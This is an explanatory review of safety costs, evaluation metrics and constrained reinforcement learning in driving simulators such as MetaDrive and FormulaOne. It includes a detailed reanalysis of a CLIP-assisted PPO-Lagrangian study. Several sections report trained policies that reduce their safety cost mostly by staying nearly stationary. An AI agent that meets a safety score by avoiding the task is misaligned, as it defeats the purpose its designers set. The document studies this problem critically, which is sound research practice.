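# Safety costs, rare events and task completion in driving simulators

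## How simulated driving agents are trained and scored

A driving simulator is a program that computes, a fraction of a second at a time, how a car and the traffic around it move. Researchers use simulators to train and test driving policies. A policy is the function that turns what the car observes into steering, braking and acceleration, and in most current research it is a neural network whose parameters change during training. Researchers use simulation because a network that learns by trial and error can make thousands of errors, which would be dangerous on a public road. However, the result depends on what the simulator contains and on what its designers chose to count as good or bad driving.

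An episode is one simulated drive, from the moment the program places the car on the road until the car arrives, fails or runs out of time. At each step of the episode, the program passes an observation to the policy, receives an action, advances every object by one time step and records what happened. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source simulator of the same name. Its observation consists of 240 distance readings with a range of 50 metres; the car's own speed, heading and distance from the road's edges; and the relative position of the next checkpoints on the route.

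There are two broad ways to train a policy. Imitation learning fits it to recordings of expert drivers. Reinforcement learning lets the policy drive, adds up a numerical reward and adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, surveyed around 100 papers and found that more than 80% used model-free methods, which learn from experience directly without first learning to predict how the world responds. One of the most common is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). After each batch of drives, PPO calculates the ratio of the new policy's probability of each recorded action to the old policy's. To keep a single batch from changing the driving too much, it removes any incentive to move that ratio more than, typically, 10 or 20% away from one.

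### Simulators, recordings and traffic that reacts

MetaDrive builds its maps by randomly joining road sections such as curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections, so it can produce as many different roads as a training run needs. It gives up visual realism for speed, and its generated scenes contain no pedestrians or cyclists. When Li and colleagues trained policies on more generated maps, the policies did better on new generated maps but no better on real road scenes imported from Waymo, the robotaxi company. A good result on generated roads is therefore weak evidence of how a policy will perform on real ones.

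CARLA, a heavier simulator, runs on the Unreal game engine and renders towns with weather and a day–night cycle, so a policy can drive from simulated cameras, lidar and radar. It also has a public leaderboard. *SMARTS* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2020) emphasizes other road users instead. Its simulator, also called SMARTS, can concentrate computing power where drivers have to negotiate, such as at merges and unprotected left turns, and can use learned policies to drive the surrounding cars there.

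*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulates small robots, including a point, a car and a racecar, that must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding marked hazards, pillars and fragile vases. It has no right-of-way rules and little that resembles traffic, so it is not a driving simulator in the ordinary sense. Researchers use it to compare learning methods, but their findings may not hold on a road.

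Other simulators start from recordings. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) present nuPlan, which combines 1,282 hours of manual driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore with a simulator that starts from the recorded scenes. They sorted the recordings into 73 scenario types and left out heavy rain and night, which would have degraded their automatic labelling. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds the recorded movements of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists around Waymo's cars, and Karnchanachari and colleagues list it at 574 hours. Waymax and GPUDrive both replay this dataset. Waymax starts each scene from a driving log, runs it for a fixed number of steps and lets the user choose which model controls each road user (*Waymax*, 2023). GPUDrive runs large numbers of scenes in parallel on graphics processors.

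The drivers in recorded traffic were responding to a particular car, and a new policy will not drive that car in the same way. Generated traffic does not have this problem. When researchers use recordings, they therefore have to decide separately what controls the tested car and what controls the other road users.

In an open-loop test, the car follows its recorded path regardless of what the policy proposes, and the score measures how close the proposals came to the human driver's path. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move the car, so a small error changes what the policy observes next, and errors can build up.

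In log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the tested car. A closed-loop test can still use log replay, and nuPlan has a separate challenge for that combination. A policy that brakes earlier than the recorded driver did may be hit from behind by a car that is only repeating its log. The opposite error also occurs when a driver who gave way to the original car gives way again, even though the new policy has left no reason to. nuPlan can instead move the other vehicles with the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule that adjusts a vehicle's speed to the vehicle ahead, which reduces the false collisions. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay their logs because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too hard to model.

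### Reward, cost and the budget

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to increase its return, the sum of its rewards over an episode. In MetaDrive, the reward at each step is the distance gained along the lane plus a small speed bonus (0.1 points at 80 km/h). At the last step, the agent gains 10 points for reaching its destination or loses 5 for crashing or leaving the road.

If a metre forward earns about one point, the penalty for a crash equals the reward for driving five metres. A crash reduces the total reward mainly by ending the episode, so the car earns nothing for the rest of the route. A crash close to the destination reduces the total by little more than the penalty and the missed arrival bonus.

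Designers could raise the penalty, but nobody knows the right figure in advance. If it is too low, the agent gains more reward by hurrying, and if it is too high, the agent does best by not driving at all. Constrained reinforcement learning instead has the simulator report a safety cost separately from the reward. In MetaDrive, this cost is 1 for every step in which the car is in collision with a vehicle, an obstacle, a sidewalk or a building. A collision does not end the episode in these experiments, so the cost can keep adding up as the car drives on. The designer sets a budget for this cost, usually written d.

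The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, a reward, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. The constrained version adds the cost and its budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, write the problem as

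maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, J_R(π) its expected return and J_C(π) its expected episode cost. "Expected" means the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. Ji and colleagues use a discounted form, in which later events count for less: with the usual discount factor of 0.99, a collision 100 steps ahead has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

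The budget limits only the average cost. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *SafeRL-Kit* that such a constraint inevitably allows some unsafe drives, and they contrast it with an instantaneous constraint, which every action has to satisfy. They also argue that in driving the cost should stay as close to zero as possible. Tetteh and Fleming set the budget, d, at 25. How loose that is depends on how long each simulator step lasts. On Safety-Gymnasium's FormulaOne track, a walled circuit with barriers, a step lasts 0.04 seconds and an episode has 1,000 steps, so a budget of 25 allows an average of one second of contact in a forty-second drive. No road authority would accept that from a real car, and the figure is useful for little beyond comparing algorithms.

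A common way to solve the problem is to fold the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, λ:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the penalty, in units of return, for each unit of cost. Training adjusts the policy to raise L and adjusts λ to lower it, without letting λ fall below zero. When average cost is over budget, the bracket is positive, so raising λ lowers L and training increases the penalty. When average cost is under budget, training reduces the penalty. PPO-Lagrangian combines this scheme with PPO.

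In each round of training in Tetteh and Fleming's set-up, the policy drives for 20,000 steps. The program then averages the total cost of the finished episodes and subtracts the budget of 25. Zhang and colleagues give the plain rule for updating λ, which adds a small multiple of this difference to λ and replaces a negative result with zero. PPO then adjusts the policy, using the new λ as the penalty per unit of cost, and the next 20,000 steps begin.

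In practice, the penalty weight λ can lag far behind the cost. In two of Tetteh and Fleming's MetaDrive runs, the mean cost of the first round was over budget by about 45 and about 150. At their learning rate of 0.035, the plain rule would have raised λ from 0.001 to roughly 1.6 in one run and 5.3 in the other, but it rose to only 0.036 in both. The program updated λ with Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each change by the recent size of such changes, so the size of the first update did not depend on how far the cost was over budget. Later updates at that learning rate changed λ by less than 0.046 each, and a run of a million steps has only 50 rounds, so λ could not get much past 2 by the end however badly the car drove.

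The update also uses only the mean cost of the episodes. Ten drives with a cost of 25 each have the same mean as ten drives in which nine have a cost of zero and one has a cost of 250, and the plain rule leaves λ unchanged in both cases.

### What the scores leave out

Training maximises return, but return varies so much with road length and traffic density that it is of little use for comparing results across scenes. Published results therefore rely on other measures.

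CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define route completion as the percentage of the planned route's distance that the car covers. It does not measure how well the car drove. A collision does not end a route on this leaderboard, so a car can hit several others and still complete 100%. The leaderboard does end a route early if the car strays more than 30 metres from it, if the car takes no action for 180 simulated seconds, or if the driving software fails, and a low percentage does not show which of these happened. The leaderboard ranks entries by a driving score, which is route completion multiplied by a penalty for infractions.

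Success rate is the share of episodes that meet the benchmark's definition of success, which in MetaDrive is arrival at the destination. An arrival is guaranteed to be free of crashes only if a crash ends the episode. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which tests a method that plans with a learned model of its surroundings, reports an arrival rate of 1.0 in MetaDrive with a mean episode cost of 2.2. The car therefore spent an average of about two steps per episode in collision or off the road, even though it always arrived. These figures are probably flattering, because the policy was tested on the same road it had trained on. Success rate also gives no credit for partial progress, so a car that stops ten metres short counts the same as one that never started.

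Collision rate is the share of episodes with at least one collision. It does not account for the number of collisions in an episode, their force or who was at fault. It also does not adjust for exposure, although a car that drives less has fewer chances to hit anything. CARLA also reports infractions per kilometre, which corrects for distance but not for the difficulty of the road. nuPlan's score penalises only collisions for which the tested car is at fault. This is fair to a car that another vehicle hits, but it can hide collisions that the tested car's odd driving helped cause. Zhou and colleagues cite California figures for 2018 in which 57% of crashes involving autonomous cars were rear-endings and 29% were sideswipes, all by other vehicles, and they attribute these to the cars' conservative driving. The figures are old, and a rear-end collision does not by itself prove that the car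 in front was hesitating, but if hesitation does contribute to such collisions, a score that counts only at-fault collisions would not detect it.

Episode cost is the sum of the safety costs in one episode. Unlike collision rate, it reflects how long contact lasted, but a long scrape along a barrier adds more to it than a short, violent impact. It doesn't measure progress. Episode costs also can't be compared between papers, even within one simulator. In MetaDrive, Li and colleagues set a budget of 1 and counted only collisions, Tetteh and Fleming set a budget of 25, and Zhang and colleagues counted both collisions and leaving the road.

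### A scorecard for three cars

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Three cars each drive the same 100 routes. Each car incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends touching something, and a collision does not end the episode.

The parked car never moves, and nothing hits it. The hurried car arrives in 92 of its 100 drives, 70 without touching anything and 22 after a minor collision with a cost of 10. In the other 8, it hits something halfway, pushes against it for 200 steps and stays stuck. The careful car arrives in 88 of its 100 drives, 4 after a minor collision with a cost of 10. In the other 12, it waits at a busy junction halfway along the route until time runs out.

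| Measure over 100 episodes | Parked | Hurried | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route completion | 0% | 96% | 94% |
| Success rate (arrival) | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| Success rate (arrival without a collision) | 0% | 70% | 84% |
| Collision rate | 0% | 30% | 4% |
| Mean episode cost | 0 | 18.2 | 0.4 |
| Episodes costing more than 100 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The hurried car has the highest route completion and the most arrivals when collisions are ignored, while the parked car has the fewest collisions and the lowest safety cost. Most people would rather share a road with the careful car, but it ranks first only when success means arriving without a collision.

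Suppose that route completion is the return and that the three cars are the only candidates. With a cost budget of 25, the hurried car is the best choice, since its average cost is within the budget despite its eight bad drives. For budgets from 0.4 to just under 18.2, the careful car is best, and with a budget of zero only the parked car qualifies. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each unit of cost gives similar results. The hurried car has the highest total when the penalty is below about 0.11 points of completion, the careful car from there up to 235 points, and the parked car beyond that. The careful car's range is wide because it rarely collides. Early in training, a policy collides often however it drives, so standing still may give it a higher total at a much lower penalty.

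Li and colleagues tested several policies on MetaDrive roads scattered with obstacles. A policy trained to imitate human drives had the lowest mean cost, 1.00, but arrived in only 1% of its episodes. The highest success rate, 80%, came from a policy trained with SAC (soft actor-critic), a reinforcement learning algorithm, with a fixed penalty for cost in its reward. Its mean cost was 3.38. SAC with a Lagrange multiplier reduced the cost to 1.90 and still arrived in 71% of episodes, which looks like a reasonable trade, although its success rate varied by about ten percentage points between training runs.

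A policy that rarely arrives can still have a high cost. In the same comparison, an offline method, which learned from the same human drives without doing any driving itself, arrived in 11% of episodes and had the highest cost of all, 6.82. Policies can also exceed their training budget in testing. The three constrained methods trained with a budget of 1, but their mean costs on the test roads were between 1.71 and 1.90.

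### Two meanings of "tail"

Most of these measures are averages, but much of the worry about automated driving concerns rare situations and a policy's worst episodes. The literature usually calls both the "tail", after the thin end of a probability distribution.

Karnchanachari and colleagues write that driving scenarios typically follow a long-tail distribution. A few types, such as following a lane, account for most driving time, while many others are rare, such as encountering a fallen tree or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. How often these situations occur does not depend on which policy is driving.

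The worst episodes depend on the policy, so a researcher finds them by running the policy many times and sorting the drives by cost. Tetteh and Fleming report a violation rate, the share of episodes that cost more than the budget, and a catastrophe rate, the share that cost more than four times the budget. With a budget of 25, the hurried car in the scorecard has a catastrophe rate of 8%. The policies that Tetteh and Fleming trained with PPO-Lagrangian had a catastrophe rate of 31.6% in their densest MetaDrive traffic, which was crowded but otherwise ordinary. That rate is too high to call such episodes rare.

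A common situation can produce a policy's worst episode, such as an ordinary left turn in which the policy misjudges a gap in traffic. A rare situation can also pass without incident, as when the car meets a fallen tree, stops and incurs no cost. To handle rare situations, researchers look for more examples or use importance sampling, which simulates rare events more often than they occur and weights the results to correct for it. To improve the worst episodes, they change the objective, for instance by limiting conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes (the worst 5%, for example). More fallen trees in the training set do little for a policy that misjudges left turns. An objective that gives extra weight to the worst episodes can only work on episodes that occur in training, which may not include a fallen tree.

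## Lower cost because the car moves less: PPO-Lagrangian in MetaDrive and FormulaOne

A policy can lower its safety cost by driving better or by driving less, and the cost alone does not show which. Tetteh and Fleming tested whether a vision–language model, a network trained to match pictures with written descriptions, could give PPO-Lagrangian advance warning of collisions. On the hardest of three MetaDrive levels, their method reduced the share of very high-cost episodes by more than a third. However, they found no sign of advance warning, and part of the reduction may have come from cars that hardly moved.

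### A cost that arrives with the collision

In these simulators, a collision adds to the cost only when it happens, so one step before impact, a car heading for a barrier at full speed has the same cost as a car on an empty road. PPO-Lagrangian can still learn which situations are dangerous because it trains a cost critic, a network that predicts how much cost will follow from a given state. But the critic learns to predict a high cost for the states before a collision only after enough collisions have happened, and the multiplier λ, the penalty per unit of cost, changes only after a whole batch of driving.

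Some benchmarks let the cost begin earlier. Ji and colleagues include hazard areas that add cost as soon as the robot enters them. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, has a cost that grows as the agent goes deeper into such an area. If the designer makes the area wider than the object inside it, the cost starts before contact. The designer still has to choose the width, and in traffic the right distance depends on speed and on what the other driver does.

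Tetteh and Fleming tried to get an early signal from pictures instead. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence, and kept it frozen during training. For MetaDrive they wrote four descriptions of good driving, such as "the car is making safe forward progress along the road", and four of bad driving, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". Every fourth step, CLIP compared a top-down picture of the scene with all eight descriptions. They averaged the matches within each group and rescaled the averages to between 0 and 1, which gave a positive score for the good descriptions and a danger score for the bad ones.

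The policy never received the pictures or the scores. It drove from 259 numbers describing the car and its surroundings, so the scores could influence it only through training. The positive score did this through a bonus added to the reward at each step:

bonus = 0.1 × κ × positive score

The confidence gate κ is a number between 0 and 1, equal to |2σ(100m) − 1|, where σ is the logistic function and m is the picture's average similarity to the good descriptions minus its average similarity to the bad ones. When both groups match equally well, m is zero and the bonus disappears. A large difference in either direction brings κ close to 1, so a picture that strongly resembles a crash would get a bonus too. In sampled videos from the hardest level, the median m was between 0.03 and 0.05, which gives a κ of 0.90 to 0.98. The gate was therefore open nearly all the time and filtered out little.

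The danger score entered the update of λ. In place of J_C − d, the gap between cost and budget, the new method used

g = (J_C − d) + 0.01 × (c̄ − 0.5)

where c̄ is the danger score averaged over the episodes in the batch. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, a June version of the work, called this an anticipatory term. They expected the danger score to rise before collisions and λ to rise earlier as a result.

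### Three MetaDrive levels, three results

The Easy level has three road sections and a traffic density of 0.1, Medium has five sections and a density of 0.2, and Hard has seven and a density of 0.35. On each level, Tetteh and Fleming trained ordinary PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline for the new method. Every run lasted a million steps with a cost budget of 25. They used 3 random seeds on Easy, 5 on Medium and 10 on Hard, because runs that differ only in their random numbers can produce very different policies. Each trained policy then drove 50 test episodes. The table compares catastrophe rates, defined here as the share of episodes with a total cost above 100.

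| Level | Runs per method | Baseline | With CLIP scores | Difference in points (95% interval) | Repeat of the CLIP runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (+5.3 to +35.3) | 25.2% |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to +14.0) | 21.2% |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) | 27.6% |

On Easy, the new method was worse with all three seeds, and Tetteh and Fleming did not find out why. Three runs per method are too few for an exact test to reach the usual significance threshold, but the result is at least a warning against using the method in light traffic. On Medium, there was no detectable effect. On Hard, the new method had the lower catastrophe rate with nine of the ten seeds. Map size and traffic both change between levels, so the results cannot show that dense traffic makes the method useful.

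The last column of the table comes from a second set of CLIP policies, five per level. Tetteh and Fleming meant these runs to test a different gate setting, but the change never took effect, so the runs accidentally replicated the first set. On Hard, the second set's catastrophe rate was 8.2 points higher than the first set's and only 4 points below the baseline. On the four seeds that both sets used, their rates differed by 11.5 points, almost as much as the reported improvement. CLIP probably does lower the catastrophe rate on Hard, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

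Two other wordings of the descriptions also produced lower catastrophe rates on Hard, 22.2% and 20.4%, which gives some support for the direction of the effect. But all three wordings are compared with the same ten baseline runs, one of which had a rate of 60%, so the three results are not independent.

The test scenes came from the training pool. MetaDrive divides a requested scene number by the size of the pool and uses the remainder, so with a pool of 10,000, scene 10,000 becomes scene 0. Tetteh and Fleming numbered their test scenes from 10,000 upwards, so they got scenes 0 to 49. They did not record which scenes came up in training, so nobody knows how many of the test scenes the policies had already driven.

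These policies are also far from driving competently. On Hard, the mean test cost was 149.8 for the baseline and 105.1 for the new method, four to six times the budget. In the last round of training, the new method's mean cost was slightly higher than the baseline's, at 43.8 against 40.9. Its advantage appeared only in the tests, which removed the random traffic and the randomness in the policy's actions that were present in training.

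### Cars that stay put

On Hard, 28.6% of the new method's test episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for the baseline. Cars earn about one point per metre, so in these episodes they travelled roughly 20 metres or less.

Of the new method's 500 episodes, 143 were inactive in this sense and 97 were catastrophes. The baseline had 26 inactive episodes and 158 catastrophes. Excluding the inactive episodes gives catastrophe rates of about 27% and 33%, which narrows the gap from 12 points to 6. This is only a rough correction, since we don't know how the inactive cars would have fared if they had driven on. Tetteh and Fleming add that the inactive episodes were concentrated in two training runs, whereas the catastrophe rate fell with nine of the ten seeds. Inactivity therefore seems to explain only part of the improvement.

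Mean return on Hard, without the CLIP bonus, rose from −653 to −468, but a car that never moves earns about zero, so returns this low must come mostly from penalties. Across all 36 MetaDrive runs, mean return and mean cost had a correlation of −0.995. Tetteh and Fleming read this as a sign that lower cost may reflect less movement. That reading is odd, because the correlation means that runs with lower costs had higher returns. A simpler explanation is that the simulator subtracted points for every step of a collision.

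If the reported reward subtracts MetaDrive's usual crash penalty of 5 for each unit of cost, adding those points back gives about 96 for the baseline on Hard and 58 for the new method. Most of what remains should be progress along the route. The totals for the baseline and the new method are 88 and 107 on Medium, and 98 and 129 on Easy. The new method therefore appears to have made less progress on Hard, the only level where its catastrophe rate fell, and more on Medium and Easy. Tetteh and Fleming do not publish this breakdown, and it depends on the assumed penalty, but it is consistent with the count of inactive episodes.

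The bonus may have encouraged waiting, because a stationary car can collect it until time runs out, while a car that arrives ends the episode. In one Hard run, the positive score averaged 0.618, which is worth up to 62 points over an episode of 1,000 steps. But policies on Easy received the same kind of bonus without becoming passive, so the bonus can't be the only cause. No MetaDrive experiment used the bonus without the gate, and the cause remains unknown.

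*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that constrained drivers stalled in simulation. One baseline survived for 9,460 steps at almost zero speed, and PPO-Lagrangian made limited progress. Another baseline kept stopping suddenly and covered even less distance than PPO-Lagrangian. Its collision rate was still high, at 0.408, so stopping does not guarantee a low cost if the car stops in the wrong place.

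### FormulaOne, where no car finished a stage

The FormulaOne track has seven goals in sequence and, at the level Tetteh and Fleming analysed, 200 barriers. They ran 1,000 test episodes with 20 policies from six methods, and no car completed a stage. The table gives averages for the 19 policies that had been trained. Path length is the distance driven, in the simulator's units, and net progress is how much closer the car came to its current goal. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) is another constrained learning method.

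| Method | Path length | Net progress | Mean cost | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 5.69 | 2.29 | 342.0 | 68.0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, unmatched baseline | 3.47 | 1.05 | 85.8 | 19.3% |
| CPO | 2.23 | 0.53 | 38.9 | 10.0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian with bonus | 1.91 | 0.57 | 21.6 | 6.0% |
| With bonus and danger term | 2.14 | 0.55 | 22.6 | 7.3% |
| With gated bonus and danger term | 2.31 | 0.40 | 15.7 | 4.4% |

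Across the six methods, mean cost correlated with path length (0.978) and net progress (0.991). The gated method in the last row is the safest by cost alone, but it also made the least progress towards the goal.

Tetteh and Fleming caution that PPO and the unmatched baseline, which drove furthest and collided the most, account for much of this relationship. Path length hardly varies among the other four methods, yet the highest mean cost is 2.5 times the lowest. Of those four, the gated method drove furthest but had the lowest cost. Across individual episodes, the correlation between path length and cost is only 0.38. Factors other than distance therefore also affect cost, even on this track.

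Dividing cost by distance would not make the comparison fair either. Barriers appear about ten times more often near the goals than elsewhere, so a car that gets further also reaches more dangerous areas. A fair comparison would need policies that can complete at least part of the route. Even then, a racetrack without traffic could not show which method would be safer on a road.

### Why the scores gave no warning

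To help as Tetteh and Fleming had hoped, the scores had to change before a collision and the learning rule had to preserve that timing, but neither happened on FormulaOne.

To test the timing, Tetteh and Fleming recorded 180 episodes from each of two sets of policies and marked every step that came shortly before a contact, using six horizons from 1 to 40 steps (0.04 to 1.6 seconds). They calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen step from before a contact has a higher score than a randomly chosen step with no contact coming, so 0.5 is chance. All 96 results for the CLIP scores, the margin m and the gate lay between 0.149 and 0.497. Using the number of steps since the start of the episode as the score did better, at 0.512 to 0.614.

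The danger score was thus lower, on average, before a contact. It also barely moved, averaging 0.626 with a standard deviation of 0.0065 over nearly 180,000 steps. An AUC well below 0.5 could be useful in reverse. Tetteh and Fleming had set an AUC of 0.60 at 20 or 40 steps as the minimum for evidence of anticipation, using the gate value relative to each episode's average. The reversed gate value reached at most 0.581 at those horizons. In June, they had illustrated the idea with a single drive in which the danger score rose several steps before the collision cost, but the larger test did not show that pattern. They have not measured the timing on MetaDrive, where pictures of traffic might give more warning.

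A better detector would not have made the danger term useful. Even if it output 1 on each of the ten steps before every collision and 0 otherwise, the update of λ would use only the batch average, which is the share of steps that fall in those ten-step windows. Shuffling the steps would not change this average, so it doesn't show that the signal came before the collisions. It shows roughly how many collisions there were, and J_C already measures their cost.

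Suppose that the average rises in a straight line with cost, so that c̄ = a + bJ_C. Write η for the weight on the danger term and τ for its reference level, which were 0.01 and 0.5 here. Training stops changing λ when g is zero, which happens when

J_C = (d + η(τ − a)) / (1 + ηb)

This is the original constraint with a different budget d. A real warning has to affect what the car does when danger appears, for example as part of the policy's observation or as a cost on that step.

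In these runs, even the change in budget was negligible. With an average danger score of 0.624, the danger term lowered the effective budget from 25 to about 24.999. In the 8,572 training rounds that Tetteh and Fleming checked, from 189 runs, the term never exceeded 0.005, while the median gap between cost and budget was 15.2. When they removed the term and recalculated λ from the recorded costs, λ changed by at most 0.00036 in any run. The term therefore did not cause the lower catastrophe rate on MetaDrive Hard.

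### The same policies against two baselines

The FormulaOne result also depends on which of Tetteh and Fleming's two versions of PPO-Lagrangian serves as the baseline. One used the same starting value of λ as the new method and the same number of training passes over each batch, 40, but had only two seeds. The other had three seeds but made only 10 passes and started λ at zero.

In the first 20 test episodes of each run, the new method had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%, which is 5.5 points worse than the matched baseline (2.5%) and 10.3 points better than the unmatched one (18.3%). Its mean cost over 50 episodes was 22.1, also worse than the matched baseline (10.7) and better than the unmatched one (108.6). The matched baseline is the fairer comparison, but two runs are very few, and the baseline's cost was unstable. It was within budget in the last round of training, at 20.9, but averaged 41.4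 over the last ten rounds, well over budget. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that nothing useful about safety can be learned from the comparison.

A single bad file can also distort an average. One of the 20 FormulaOne runs had saved only its untrained starting policy, which had a mean cost of 308. Including it would have raised the average for PPO-Lagrangian with the bonus from 21.6 to 117.1.

In the June version, Tetteh and Fleming reported that only the new method kept a substantial return on FormulaOne, about 40, with its cost within budget in most runs. They dismissed the baseline's lower catastrophe rate because that car hardly moved. But the return of 40 included the CLIP bonus, which adds about 63 points over a 1,000-step episode when the gate is fully open. When they tested the policies without the bonus for the September version, the new method and the matched baseline both had a return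 of 0.06, so neither car was making meaningful progress.

The June version's main MetaDrive result, a fall in the catastrophe rate on Medium from 41% to 26%, disappeared too. The scenes were supposedly unseen, and the interval excluded zero. According to the September version, those scenes had also come from the training pool, and the earlier tests had used random traffic and reused one simulator across episodes. After Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic, started a new simulator for each episode and tested more episodes, the rates were 26% and 28%, with most of the change in the baseline. The trained policies differed as well, so we can't tell which correction mattered most.

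### What to report beside cost

For MetaDrive, Tetteh and Fleming report return, cost, and the rates of violations and catastrophes, but not route completion or arrivals, which a reader would need most. Separate averages for cost and arrival would help, but it would be better to count how many episodes arrived within the cost budget, arrived over it, stopped short within it, and stopped short over it. A parked car would then count as stopping short, however low its cost. Results from Waymo, nuPlan and SMARTS scenes in which cost and success improve together suggest that this test is reasonable. A reader would still need to know the size of the worst costs, which is the subject of *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026).

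Reported return should exclude any bonus added for training, and progress should be reported separately from penalties. The baseline should have the same training settings as the new method. Results should be shown for each run, since two sets of runs with identical settings differed here by about eight points. Whether the test scenes were available during training also matters.

On MetaDrive Hard, counting safety and task outcomes together for each episode could settle most of what the 12.2-point drop leaves open. The policy would be a safer driver if arrivals within budget had replaced the missing catastrophes. If the car had instead stayed near the start in those episodes, the policy would have avoided the crashes mainly by not making the trip.

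## Cost and success improving together: results in Waymo, nuPlan and SMARTS scenes

Driving policies sometimes become safer and reach their destinations more often at the same time. A poor policy can improve in both respects, but the best policy possible in a simulator can reach its destination more often only by driving less safely.

### The frontier between cost and success

In a hypothetical case, success is the only reward and three policies are available. The first keeps the car parked, so it has no cost and never arrives. A cautious policy arrives in 80% of episodes at a mean cost of 1, and a fast one arrives in 90% at a mean cost of 4. Tossing a coin between the cautious and fast policies before each episode gives 85% success at a mean cost of 2.5. On a graph of success against cost, mixing two policies in different proportions gives the points on the straight line between them. If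 no other policy does better, the lines from parked to cautious and from cautious to fast form the frontier, which is the highest success rate attainable at each cost.

A fourth policy, which arrives in 60% of episodes at a cost of 3, is inside the frontier. Replacing it with the cautious policy raises success by 20 points and cuts the cost by two-thirds. No switch from the cautious policy improves both measures. Each further point of success adds 0.3 to the cost, and mixing in the parked car to halve the cost also halves the success rate.

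Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, if every policy with the highest possible return is over budget, the best policy within the budget uses all of it. If a policy left some budget unused, mixing in a little of a highest-return policy would increase its return while keeping it within the limit. In the example, with a budget of 2, the best choice is to use the cautious policy two-thirds of the time and the fast one otherwise, which gives a success rate of 83%.

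During training nobody knows where the frontier is, but there is a local test. Write g_r for the change in the network's parameters that raises return fastest, and g_c for the change that raises cost fastest. When the two point partly the same way, following g_r also raises cost. Training can then remove the shared part:

g_r − (⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²) g_c

A small step in the remaining direction raises return and leaves cost roughly unchanged, and tilting the step slightly against g_c lowers cost as well. Some small step therefore improves both unless g_r and g_c point in exactly the same direction. A network can get stuck at a point where they do, well short of the true frontier, because the proof covers all possible policies, including those the network cannot represent or find. Fan and colleagues ran one experiment, a small-robot task, and gained reward by letting cost rise towards its limit,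 so their result shows better use of the cost budget rather than an improvement in both reward and cost.

### Early claims in MetaDrive

In their 2022 SafeRL-Kit paper, Zhang and colleagues compared five methods in MetaDrive with twice the usual traffic. Recovery RL, which hands control to a second policy when it predicts danger, had the highest success rate (78%) and the highest mean cost (14.18). Feasible actor-critic, which learns a separate penalty weight for each state, had the lowest success rate (68%) and the lowest cost (3.29). But two other methods had the same success rate, 73%, at very different costs. Safety Layer, which corrects each action separately, had a cost of 12.91, while exact penalty optimisation (EPO), which uses one fixed penalty for going over budget, had a cost of 4.29. Cost could therefore be cut to about a third of Safety Layer's without lowering the success rate.

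In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) kept the usual limit on expected episode cost and added a short-term constraint, for which a network checks whether the car will stay in acceptable states over the next few steps. Rules on speed, heading and time to collision define the acceptable states. Each constraint has its own Lagrange multiplier. On 20 unseen maps, the car arrived in 91% of episodes at a mean cost of 1.31 with this method, compared with 71% at 15.25 with plain PPO and 63% at 2.56 with PPO-Lagrangian.

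An ordinary constraint thus reduced both cost and arrivals, while adding the extra one lowered cost and increased arrivals. The comparison with the SafeRL-Kit methods is weaker because Hu and colleagues probably copied those scores from Zhang and colleagues, whose policies trained for one million steps rather than Hu's ten million. The scores match to the last digit, as do all but one of the error margins. The gain also varied by road type. At roundabouts, the new method arrived in 94% of drives, compared with 72% for EPO, but its cost was higher, at 0.88 compared with 0.60.

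Later results suggest that safety cost and task success improve together under narrower conditions than earlier work claimed. Tetteh and Fleming found a lower catastrophe rate on only one of three MetaDrive levels, and part of that drop may have come from cars that barely moved. Results are more promising for a method that gives the policy a forecast of its own violations.

### Learning to predict the next violation

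In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the excessive caution of constrained agents to failures early in training. They illustrate this with a small grid world in which stepping into water brings a penalty and ends the episode. Their agent soon learned to move back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out. When its observation also included the distance to the nearest water, it explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

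*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) applies SRPL to recorded traffic. A car cannot directly read how many steps remain before a violation, meaning a collision or departure from the road, so SRPL learns to estimate this number. After each drive, the program works backwards through the recording and labels every state with the number of steps until the next violation. The state where the violation happens gets 0, and a state with no violation in the next 60 steps gets 60. The program then sorts the labels into 30 bins. Each bin covers two steps, except the last, which holds everything from 58 steps upwards, including all states from drives without a violation.

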